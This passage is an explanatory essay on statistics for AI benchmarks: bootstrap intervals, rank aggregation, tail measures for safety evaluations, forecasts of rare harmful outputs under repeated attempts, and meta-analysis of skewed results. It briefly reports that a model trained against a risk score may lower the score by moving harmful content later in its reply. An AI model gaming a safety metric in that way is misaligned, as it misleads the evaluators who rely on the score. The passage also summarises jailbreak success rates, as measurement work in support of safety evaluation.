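4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

"Stratified" means that the draws stay within each task, so no repetition leaves out a task or counts one twice. The method works for summaries whose standard error has no convenient formula. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a study in which a language model speeds up program loops, measured each of 150 programs 40 times and took the geometric mean of the 150 median speed-ups. It computed its interval from 1,000 repetitions of the same procedure.

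To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER another 100 times per game, drew 10,000 small sets from the 200 runs and counted how often the interval contained the value from all 200. Ten runs per game gave good intervals, but intervals from three runs contained that value less than 95% of the time.

The arithmetic for a mean helps explain the failure. Runs lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so resampling N runs gives, on average, only (N − 1)/N of the correct variance. With three runs, the interval is about 18% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 89% of the time if the mean over tasks is roughly normal. With ten runs, the interval is only 5% too narrow.

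So few runs are workable only because the tasks are pooled. A bootstrap interval for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs. But the pooled interval reflects only how results might vary across new runs on the same tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, to estimate how an algorithm might do on a different selection, the intervals became much wider. Claims about performance beyond the tested tasks need these wider intervals.

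### Ranking by ranks

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues approached the problem as one of voting, in *What are the best systems?* (2022). Each task "votes" by ranking the systems, and a rule combines the votes. Their ideal is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking σ that disagrees least with the task rankings σᵗ:

Kemeny consensus = the σ that minimises Σₜ d(σᵗ, σ)

Here d is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in opposite orders. Finding this ranking can take too long when there are many systems, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count, which adds up each system's places in the rankings and puts the system with the lowest sum first.

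Their small example has three systems, X, Y and Z, and six tasks on which lower scores are better. The totals are 16.72, 19.61 and 20.23, so X wins by the mean. But X wins because of the third task, where it scores 10 against 13 and 15 for the others, and where the numbers are much larger than on the other tasks. Dividing that task's scores by ten, as a change of units might, would make the totals 7.72, 7.91 and 6.73, and Z would win. The sums of ranks are 13, 12 and 11 in either unit, so Z wins by ranks in both cases.

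Pooling ranks was also less sensitive to corrupted data than averaging scores. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, Colombo and colleagues replaced the scores on some tasks with scores that favoured the reverse of the true order. Corrupting two to five tasks, depending on how clearly the systems differed, made the ranking by mean score badly wrong. It took 10 or 11 corrupted tasks to make the ranking from their best rank-based method as wrong.

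On real benchmarks the change is smaller. The two methods agreed on the best system on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, three collections of language tasks. The full rankings were similar, but lower places could differ noticeably. The system that ranked third on XTREME by the mean was sixth by ranks.

Ranks discard the size of differences between scores. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that a difference of 0.0001 affects a rank in the same way as one of 1,000. In the ten-task example, B would have the same rank sum if its speed-up on every task were 2.01 instead of 3.0, since A's nine ordinary scores are all 2.0 or less.

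Ranks can also make the order of two systems depend on a third, which cannot happen with plain averages of fixed scores. Suppose P beats Q on three tasks and Q beats P on two. P's rank sum is 7 and Q's is 8, so P is first. Then system R is added, and it comes last on the three tasks that P wins and between Q and P on the other two. P's sum rises to 9 and Q's stays at 8, so Q is now first, although neither system's scores have changed.

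The Kemeny consensus would keep P first here, because P beats each rival on three of the five tasks. But Arrow's impossibility theorem, summarised in *ArrowFlow* (2026), implies that no method based only on ranks can avoid the problem in every case. For three or more systems, no such method can always meet three conditions: it ranks one system above another if every task does, it orders any two systems without regard to the others, and it lets no single task dictate the result. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* notes that methods that use the size of the differences can escape the theorem. Ranks resist scale because they discard this information.

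This dependence is a drawback for a leaderboard that adds systems every month, because a new system may change the order of the existing ones. Ranks are most useful when the set of systems is fixed and the tasks' scales can't sensibly be converted into one another.

### What benchmarks choose, and when the extremes are real

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do not all use the same summary. Reinforcement-learning researchers still mostly follow Agarwal and colleagues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals, after averaging the variants of each game so that games with more variants do not count for more. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) also uses the IQM on Atari 100k, names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that inflate the mean, and adds a performance profile.

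Speed benchmarks tend to use means suited to ratios, such as the geometric mean. In KernelGenBench, Zang and colleagues take geometric means over each operation's test cases and then over operations, so operations with more test cases get no extra weight. They describe the median as the most conservative choice and the interquartile mean (IQM) as a stable compromise.

None of these summaries settles which tasks to include. KernelGenBench's speed-ups cover only the operations that a system solved. The agent AutoKernel, with the model Qwen3.5-27b, has the highest overall speed-up, 1.02, but solved only 47% of the operations. Claude Code with Opus-4.6 solved 87%, with a speed-up of 0.78. Zang and colleagues therefore warn against ranking methods by speed-up alone.

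A more basic objection to robust summaries is that an extreme score may be the most important result in the data. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific computing programs, traces its highest speed-ups to a few cases where models found a fundamentally better way to restructure the program, and the remaining gains to minor clean-ups. A median over those programs would mostly reflect the clean-ups and hide the largest speed-ups.

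Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about Atari 100k in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and add that trimming can also hide failures. They list the average score of four agents on each of the 26 games, from 6.35 on Boxing down to 0.014 on Seaquest. The mean of the list is 1.10, above human level, although the agents match or beat the human on only ten games. The median (0.67) and the IQM (0.64) describe the middle of the list more fairly. But the IQM would stay the same if the agents played Seaquest 14 times better or Boxing half as well. The optimality gap with a target of 1 would reflect the improvement on Seaquest but not the decline on Boxing.

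A summary can also hide whole failed runs. In *SUN* (2026), a study of how agents explore, one method ranks second by the IQM but fifth by the median. It fails on some runs in the two hardest mazes, and the IQM excludes those runs. A reader who needs a dependable agent would want to know about them, and a trimmed average is unsuitable for measuring rare, severe failures.

Lim and colleagues propose splitting the games into the 13 on which agents do best relative to humans and the 13 on which they do worst, then taking the harmonic mean of the two group averages. For the four agents' list, the group averages are 2.01 and 0.19, and the result is 0.34. The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the weaker group's average, so very high scores on easy games cannot make up for failure on hard ones. But the grouping depends on how those four agents performed, and choosing different agents could move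 games between groups.

A simpler approach is to report several summaries together. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the IQM with the optimality gap, the probability of improvement and a performance profile, and they found that algorithms sometimes ranked differently on different measures. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) also found that the apparent best algorithm depends on the metric, the data and the tuning budget. When the measures disagree, a reader can see that the systems have different strengths. But a developer also has several numbers to choose from, so it helps to name the main one before seeing the results.

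Accelerate Bench, a set of 32 scientific programs that coding agents try to speed up, shows why a second summary score can be useful. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the average share of running time saved as their main score, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 67.4% to 59.4%. But Opus 5.5 leads by 3.94 to 3.83 on the geometric mean of the speed-ups. The share saved can't exceed 100%, so going from 5 to 10 times the original speed adds only 10 percentage points, while going from the original speed to 1.25 times adds 20. In the geometric mean, going from 5 to 10 times counts as much as any other doubling.

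Liu and colleagues also report how many programs reach given speed-ups. These counts form a coarse performance profile and explain the reversal. Sonnet 5.5 made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times faster, while Opus 5.5 did so for 27. The provider's safety system stopped three of the other five runs, and these count as no speed-up. Without those three runs, Opus 5.5's geometric mean would be about 4.5. On these figures, someone with a mixed set of programs would choose Sonnet 5.5. Someone with a few very slow programs might reasonably try Opus 5.5 first, though each agent had only one run per program.

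## Safety evaluations in which the extreme scores matter most

The highest severity scores provide most of the evidence about how likely a model is to do something seriously harmful, so a summary that trims them discards what the evaluator wanted to measure. Limiting the influence of one speed-up of 60 is reasonable, by contrast, because the aim there is to estimate how fast a program usually runs.

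### Two models with the same mean

Suppose an evaluator grades 100 transcripts (records of conversations or agent runs) per model on a severity scale from 1 (harmless) to 10. Model X scores 1 on 55 transcripts and 2 on the other 45. Model Y scores 1 on 95 transcripts and 10 on the other five.

| Summary (lower is better) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
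| IQM | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 0% | 5% |
| 90th percentile | 2 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 2 | 10 |
| Mean of the worst 5 transcripts | 2 | 10 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | 2 | 5.5 |

The mean and the median do not distinguish the models, and the IQM, which averages the middle half of the scores, favours Y despite its five severe failures. The IQM drops each model's 25 highest scores, which include all of Y's failures but only 25 of X's 45 scores of 2. Y could score 10 on 25 transcripts and its IQM would still be 1.0. Other robust summaries also wrongly favour Y. The geometric mean is 1.37 for X and 1.12 for Y, and in a random pair of transcripts, one from each model, Y has the lower score 69% of the time, with ties counting as half.

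The last five rows keep at least part of the tail. The share above a threshold is the easiest to interpret, and it does not assume that a score of 10 is five times as bad as a score of 2. But it depends on the threshold. If the threshold is a score of 2 or more, X looks worse than Y (45% against 5%). An upper quantile can miss a tail entirely, as the 90th percentile does for Y. The mean of the worst k results tends to rise as an evaluator adds transcripts, so it is only comparable between models with the same number of transcripts.

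Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), avoids that drift by averaging a fixed share of the results, such as the worst 5%. Some authors instead define it as the average of all scores at or above the 95th percentile. The two definitions agree for continuous scores but may differ for whole-number grades. Y's 95th-lowest score is 1, so the second definition averages all 100 of its transcripts and gives 1.45, against 2 for X, which makes Y look safer than X despite its severe failures.

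Comparing whole distributions avoids the need to choose a cut-off. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compares models by stochastic dominance. For harm scores, one model second-order dominates another if its average over its worst results is never higher than the other's, whatever share of results counts as the worst. X dominates Y in this sense, because Y's average is higher for every share below 45% and the two are equal from 45% up. In many real pairs neither model dominates, because one is worse over, for example, its worst 1% and the other over its worst 20%.

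### Tail measures beside means

How often the worst scores change a ranking has to be measured. In *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), three language models graded eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Two of the graders were also among the eleven models. *SHARP* combines the grades for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability into one risk score per prompt, then reports each model's mean score and its expected shortfall, which is the mean over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45.

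The rankings by mean and by shortfall differ only in the order of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude has the slightly lower mean (0.449 against 0.463) but the higher shortfall (3.78 against 3.50). The abstract of *SHARP* mentions more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar average risk, but the published results for the combined score contain no such pair. Models whose means are within 10% of each other have shortfalls within 15%. Pairs like X and Y are possible, but none occurred among these eleven models.

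The choice of scale mattered more. On a version of the score that cannot exceed 1, ten of the eleven models had a shortfall between 0.96 and 1.00, too close together to be useful. Abhishek and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic version without a ceiling, where those ten range from 3.5 to 8.4. The intervals of some neighbouring models still overlap, and Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them strictly.

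The mean and tail differ more in a benchmark of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with the base models they came from on truthfulness, safety and efficiency. Safety covers ten categories of harm. The reasoning models did 2.9 points worse averaged over all ten categories, 8.2 points worse on each model's worst three, and 11.3 points worse on each model's worst one.

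This "worst-k risk" averages category scores, not transcripts. Each category score is the share of prompts on which an attack succeeded, so one catastrophic answer hardly affects it. Picking the worst of ten noisy scores also exaggerates how bad a model is, for the same reason that picking the best of ten evaluations made CURL look better than it was. Chen and colleagues provide a check on this exaggeration. Experts chose three especially important categories before seeing any results, and the gap on those was 6.1 points.

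### What a published mean lets a reader recover

If a developer's safety report or an automated audit gives only a mean severity score, a reader can still work out the worst distribution compatible with it. On a scale that starts at 1, a mean of m limits how many transcripts can score t or more:

share scoring t or more ≤ (m − 1) / (t − 1)

If the mean score is 1.45, at most 5% of transcripts can have scored 10, and at most 7.5% can have scored 7 or more. Y is exactly this worst case, but the same mean is also possible with no severe failures.

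A standard deviation s narrows the range considerably:

share scoring t or more ≤ s² / (s² + (t − m)²), for t above the mean

X has a standard deviation of 0.50, so at most 0.3% of its transcripts can have scored 10, which means none if there are 100 transcripts. Y has a standard deviation of 1.96, so up to 5% of its transcripts can have scored 10. If a report omits the standard deviation but gives error bars that reflect variation between transcripts, readers can calculate it by multiplying the standard error by √n, where n is the number of transcripts. X's 95% interval runs from 1.35 to 1.55 and Y's from about 1.1 to 1.8. Equal means with such different error bars are a reason to suspect a tail of extreme scores in Y.

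Counts at each of the ten severity levels would be even better, because a reader could then compute every row of the table above. These have to be counts of single transcripts. If an auditor runs each scenario ten times and averages the scores before counting, a scenario with nine scores of 1 and one of 10 is recorded as 1.9, which looks harmless.

### What zero observed failures rule out

X's record contains no severe failure, but 100 transcripts are too few to show that its failure rate is close to zero. The upper 95% limit is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

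(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to exp(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no failures, the upper limit is about 1% for 300 runs and 3% for X's 100 transcripts. The Wilson interval for Y, which had five failures, runs from 2% to 11%, so the two models' true rates could be similar. If five failures fell at random among the 200 transcripts, all five would belong to the same model about 6% of the time.

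The rule assumes independent runs, drawn from the same mix of inputs as real use, and a grader that catches every failure. Ten runs on each of 30 prompts are not 300 independent runs. In the extreme case where every run on a prompt has the same outcome, they count as only 30 independent runs, and the limit rises to about 10%.

Small failure rates matter in deployment because models are used so many times. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, a test of 300 runs has a 99.7% chance of finding no failures, but a million uses would produce about ten. A 300-run test that finds no failures is compatible with anything from none to about 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to ten would take 300,000 runs without a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a one-in-a-million failure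 in a model that answers a million queries a day. That model would produce one harmful output a day on average, although about 37% of days would have none.

Testing each request once also does not show how risk is spread across requests. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small and medium-sized models, first taking a single answer per request and then sampling 10,000. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request and less safe after that.

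Such figures require a very accurate grader. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, its errors alone would mark about 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for a whole topic.

### From per-item rates to repeated attempts

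Two tests with the same average failure rate can differ widely in how many prompts produce a failure over many attempts. Suppose each test has 100 prompts and an average failure rate of 1%. In the first, every prompt has a 1% chance of producing a failure at each attempt. In the second, one prompt always produces one and the other 99 never do. After 100 attempts per prompt, about 63% of the prompts in the first test have produced at least one failure, compared with 1% in the second.

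Researchers who plotted such curves for real models found a puzzling regularity. With k attempts per item, the share of items on which no attempt had worked fell roughly as a power of k, both for mathematics problems and for attempts to obtain harmful answers. Yet for a single item with success rate p, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially and so much faster than any power. (In this literature "success" means that the behaviour occurs, whether it is a correct proof or a harmful answer.)

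Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to items with very small success rates. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to exp(−kp). If the density of items near p = 0 is C × p^(b−1), then averaging over items gives:

share with no success after k attempts ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) exp(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the share of items with no success after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. Easy items drop out early, so the curve at large k depends almost entirely on the number of very hard items. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in the average requires this kind of pile-up of success rates near zero.

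They checked the explanation on existing data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Individual items followed the exponential curve, and most models had the predicted pile-up. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the sampling budget and so had no group of very resistant prompts. As the theory predicts, its share of prompts without a harmful answer fell faster than any power of k.

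The theory also suggests forecasting the curve for many attempts by estimating the spread of per-item rates from a few. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found faults in both methods. The line fit assumes that the points on the curve are independent, but they come from the same samples, and a power law may only appear at values of k beyond those tested. The earlier method for estimating the spread sorted success rates into bins of unequal width, which biased the estimate downwards.

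Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta-binomial model, in which item rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve with two parameters) and the number of successes on each item is binomial. They fitted it to 10,000 attempts in total and compared its forecasts with the results of 10,000 attempts on every item. The forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the older methods in every setting they tried. The model assumes that each item's rate stays fixed and that attempts are independent, so it does not cover a user who learns from one refusal how to phrase the next request.

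*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same model but bases the forecast on an observed point. For example, if 40% of prompts have produced no harmful answer after 100 attempts and the exponent is 0.5, then a hundredfold increase in attempts divides that share by ten, to 4%.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

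Repeated attempts on a fixed set of prompts are one way to reach rare failures. In deployment, users also bring new prompts, and a few of these may be far riskier than any in the test. Extreme-value theory is the standard tool for extrapolating from the test scores to these riskier prompts. Its central theorem, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) restates, describes the limiting distribution of maxima, as the central limit theorem does for averages. If the highest of n independent scores, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a distribution as n grows, that distribution must be one of three: the Fréchet for heavy tails such as the Pareto, the Weibull for scores with a ceiling, or the Gumbel for many tails in between. Only the highest scores inform the fit, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of tests, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme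 Value Theory* (2026) points out.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to language models. They first measure, for each test query, the probability p that an output shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives a usable number even when no sampled output has shown it. They convert p to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume the Gumbel case, in which the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line at the top:

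log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Setting S to 1/n gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries, −(log n + b)/a. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to that score:

| Queries | Highest expected ψ | Probability of the behaviour per output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
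| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

If each step added 0.4 or 0.6 instead, the last forecast would be 13% or 26%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The first method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method's errors have a long tail. The method did better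 on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit.

These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and used test and deployment queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

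Their analysis divides the error into parts. Chance variation among the top ten scores usually pushes the forecast too high. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or if the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their constructed experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 random prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 later prompts have a 94% chance of containing at least one. Missing prompts of this kind may explain why the two studies disagree, since Jones and colleagues generated their queries for each substance from a single instruction, and real prompts are much more varied.

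A better curve cannot make up for a test that lacks the dangerous kind of prompt, because the common prompts may carry no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until its highest risk scores follow the line. On new sets of the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The method requires scores from a large set of prompts during training. They also caution that training against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, for instance if the model produces the harmful content later in its reply.

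## Combining studies that report skewed results in different forms

Anyone with the individual scores can compute an IQM, a geometric mean or a tail measure. But a reader of published studies often has only two or three figures from each, such as a mean and standard deviation (SD) from one, a median and quartiles from another and a geometric mean from a third. To pool the studies, the reader has to estimate the same statistics for each one, and those estimates depend on an assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

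### A quick check for skew

Deeks and colleagues describe a rough check that needs only the mean, the SD and the lowest possible score:

skew ratio = (mean − lowest possible value) / SD

The mean minus the lowest possible score, divided by the SD, gives a ratio that can reveal skew. A ratio below 2 suggests skew, and a ratio below 1 is strong evidence of it. If the scores have a known maximum instead, the numerator is the maximum minus the mean. The cut-offs make sense because a bell curve puts about 16% of values more than one SD below its mean. If the lowest possible score is only one SD below the mean, those values would be impossible, so the real distribution must have another shape. A speed-up cannot be below 0, so system A's ten scores, with a mean of 7.31 and an SD of 18.5, have a ratio of 0.4.

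The check can miss skew. Log-normal scores with σ = 0.4 are clearly skewed (skewness 1.3) but pass with a ratio of 2.4. System A's nine ordinary scores also pass, with a ratio of 4.8. The check can also give a false alarm, because a low ratio only shows that the scores do not follow a bell curve. Model X in the safety example scored 1 on 55 transcripts and 2 on 45, which is nearly symmetrical, but its ratio is 0.9. The check does not work for quantities without a known limit, such as hours saved, which can be negative.

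A mislabelled figure can also make the check unreliable. Mikolajewicz and Komarova (2019), in *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research*, warn that authors and reviewers often confuse the SD with the standard error (SE). If a reader took system A's SE of 5.86 for its SD, the ratio would be 1.2 instead of 0.4.

When a study reports the minimum, median and maximum of n scores, a reader can use a test by Shi and colleagues, which *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* describes:

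T = (minimum + maximum − 2 × median) / (maximum − minimum)

The scores are significantly skewed to the right if T exceeds 1/ln(n + 9) + 2.5/(n + 1). For system A, T is 0.99 and the threshold is 0.57.

A general rule of dropping studies with skewed results would be a form of selective inclusion. It would discard a study that reported all ten of system A's scores and keep one that had missed the score of 60. Pillinger, Osimo and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-analysis of Immune Parameters, Variability, and Assessment of Modal Distribution*, removed data sets with a ratio below 1, but only in a secondary analysis to see whether their conclusions held.

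### Three conversions between raw and logarithmic results

Higgins, White and Anzures-Cabrera (2008), in *Meta-analysis of skewed data*, compared three ways of converting results for two groups, such as programmers with and without an AI tool. Method 1 assumes that each group's scores are log-normal, with its own spread. It estimates the mean μ and SD σ of the logarithms from the raw mean x̄ and SD s:

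σ² = ln(1 + s²/x̄²)

μ = ln x̄ − σ²/2

The estimated geometric mean is exp(μ). Subtracting one group's μ from the other's gives their difference on the log scale, and exponentiating that gives the ratio of their geometric means.

Method 2 also assumes log-normal scores, but with the same σ in both groups. The two σ²/2 terms then cancel, so the log difference is ln(x̄₁/x̄₂). Method 3 drops the log-normal assumption and divides the raw difference by the average of the two group means. The result approximates the log difference well if the effect is small and the two groups' score distributions have a similar shape.

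Higgins and colleagues applied the methods to 14 studies of whether carriers of a gene variant have more triglycerides (a type of fat) in their blood. In one study, the mean level was 1.12 (SD 0.34) in carriers and 0.99 (SD 0.80) in non-carriers. Method 2 gives a log difference of 0.12, meaning that carriers' levels are typically 13% higher. Method 1 gives 0.33, or 39% higher. The non-carriers' larger SD implies more skew, so method 1 puts their typical level further below their mean.

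They also simulated 10,000 studies for each of several conditions and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true log difference. The simulated studies below had log-normal scores and 100 people per group.

| | Method 1 (separate spreads) | Method 2 (common spread) | Method 3 (scaled difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled log difference, 14 studies | 0.154 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| I², 14 studies | 75% | 15% | 0% |
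| Coverage when σ is 1 in both groups | 99.7% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| Coverage when σ is 1 and 0.5 | 98.0% | 17.5% | 28.3% |

The pooled differences correspond to levels 17% and 10% higher in carriers. Most of the heterogeneity under method 1 comes from three studies in which the two groups had very different SDs. Much of the disagreement between studies depends on the choice of conversion, but a reader who saw only the I² of 75% might look for biological reasons for it.

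Method 1 is still the safer default because, in the simulations, methods 2 and 3 turn a difference in spread into a false difference in typical values. Method 1 avoids this, but its intervals can be much too wide. With σ = 1 in both groups, its average estimated standard error was 0.45, although the estimates varied by only 0.18. A meta-analysis would therefore give such studies too little weight. Higgins and colleagues recommend method 1 when the spreads are likely to differ and method 2, which is more precise, when they are similar.

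In AI comparisons the spreads may well differ, because a tool can greatly affect a few tasks and barely affect the rest. Systems A and B are an extreme case. Method 2 compares their raw means and puts A ahead by a factor of 2.4. Method 1 gives A a geometric mean of 2.68, which puts B ahead by 12%. A's true geometric mean is 2.08, which puts B ahead by 44%. Method 1 gets the order right but understates B's lead, because A's scores, nine similar ones and one of 60, are far from log-normal.

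Readers should also check that a study's raw and logarithmic figures are compatible. A geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean of the same scores. In the largest of the 14 studies, the carriers' mean logarithm of 1.05 implies a geometric mean of 2.86, but their arithmetic mean is 2.10. The study may have used the logarithm of one plus each value, a common way to handle zeros. That would also explain why its reported log difference, 0.073, is well below the 0.126 from method 2.

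### The same ten scores in three forms

A median and quartiles can also be converted if the scores are log-normal. The logarithm of the median then estimates μ, and ln(upper quartile / lower quartile) / 1.35 estimates σ. Training slides from Cochrane (2010) suggest converting such figures to the logarithmic scale and then combining them with other studies by the Higgins methods. System A's ten scores give three different answers, depending on the form in which a study reports them:

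| Figures reported | Estimated geometric mean | Estimated σ | Estimated arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 7.31, SD 18.5 | 2.68 | 1.42 | 7.31 |
| Median 1.45, quartiles 1.2 and 1.8 | 1.45 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| Geometric mean 2.08, σ 1.20 | 2.08 | 1.20 | 4.25 |

For log-normal scores, the three rows would roughly match. Here the quartiles don't reflect the score of 60, and no formula can recover it from them. If a reader mistook the rows for three separate studies, the results would appear to conflict even though the system had behaved identically in each.

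Researchers disagree about how well such conversions work under skew. *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size* tests a formula that estimates the SD from the range and quartiles, and reports errors below 10% for most sample sizes, even for log-normal scores with σ = 1. *Simulation-based estimation of mean and standard deviation for meta-analysis* tests the same formula on log-normal data and reports that its errors are large under strong skew and grow with the sample size. The first paper tested samples of up to 201 scores, which may explain part of the difference. The second paper proposes simulating data with many trial settings and keeping those that reproduce the reported figures. This method's errors were also large in small, skewed samples but approached zero in large ones.

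Deeks and colleagues advise against mixing raw and log-transformed results in one meta-analysis. A raw difference of 0.5 might mean half an hour, while a log difference of 0.5 means a ratio of 1.65. Some papers also report a geometric mean with exp(σ) labelled as its SD. System A's result would then appear as "2.08, SD 3.31". The 3.31 is a factor to multiply or divide the mean by, so a reader should take its logarithm before using it.

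Higgins and colleagues list several criteria for choosing the common scale, including which form most studies report, which has less skew and how people will use the result. For AI tools, the choice should usually depend on the use. A company that wants to know the total hours saved needs arithmetic means, even if the logarithmic scale is more convenient.

### Why precision weights discard the tail

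Reviewers still have to decide how much weight to give each study after converting them all to the same form. Suppose one laboratory reports system A's speed-ups on all ten tasks, with a mean of 7.31 and a standard error of 5.86. Another leaves out the task with the extreme score and reports a mean of 1.46 and a standard error of 0.10 for the other nine. Inverse-variance weighting gives the nine-task result about 3,400 times the weight of the ten-task result, so the pooled speed-up is 1.46. The plain mean of all 19 results is 4.54.

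As system A's confidence intervals showed, samples that miss the extreme score have both a low mean and a small standard error, so they get nearly all the weight. More studies do not help. If a hundred laboratories each drew ten tasks from the same large pool, the 35 or so that missed the extreme score would determine the weighted average, which would stay below 1.5. (The same link between means and standard errors can look like a sign of missing studies.)

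Mikolajewicz and Komarova state conditions under which inverse-variance weights are valid, including random sampling error and equal variance across the reported effects. If either fails, they suggest weighting by sample size, which gives 4.54 here. They also suggest checking whether the studies' SDs are related to their sample sizes, since an SD should not depend on the number of scores. They found such a relationship in one of their two data sets and judged inverse-variance weights unsuitable for it. For skewed AI scores, plotting each study's mean against its standard error is also useful, because precision weights will pull the average down if the two rise together.

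Taking logarithms reduces the problem but does not remove it. On the logarithmic scale, the nine-task laboratory has about 32 times the weight of the other laboratory. The pooled geometric mean is 1.45, still close to the result without the extreme score.

### What a random-effects model can and cannot detect

A random-effects model gives more even weights when studies disagree by more than chance would explain. The DerSimonian–Laird method measures the disagreement between k studies with a statistic called Q:

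Q = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − m)²

Here wᵢ is 1/SEᵢ² and m is the fixed-effect average. If the true effects were all the same, Q would be about k − 1 on average. The excess gives the between-study variance τ² and the heterogeneity I²:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

τ² and I² are both set to zero if Q is below k − 1. The three invented studies of a prompting method had gains of 10, 4 and 1 points, with standard errors of 4, 2 and 1. Their fixed-effect average is 2, so Q is 64/16 + 4/4 + 1/1 = 6. The denominator for τ² is 0.5, which makes τ² (6 − 2)/0.5 = 8. I² is 4/6, or 67%.

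The estimate of τ² can depend heavily on the method. Hedges's estimator takes the ordinary variance of the three results, 21, and subtracts the average squared standard error, 7. That gives a τ² of 14 and a pooled gain of 4.0, compared with 3.6 under DerSimonian–Laird. If the DerSimonian–Laird figures were exactly right, about 95% of true gains would lie between −1.9 and 9.2 points, so the prompting method would make some agents worse.

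The random-effects model estimates no heterogeneity between the two laboratories that tested system A, despite the difference between 7.31 and 1.46. Q is 0.999, just below k − 1 = 1, so τ² and I² are both zero and the random-effects result is the same 1.46. Hedges's estimator also gives a τ² of zero.

If one score lies a distance D above the average of the others, it raises the mean of n scores by D/n. If the other scores hardly vary, the standard error is also almost exactly D/n. The mean of the study with the extreme score is therefore about one standard error from the mean of the study without it, however large D is. So an I² of zero is weak evidence of agreement when one study has a far larger standard error than the rest.

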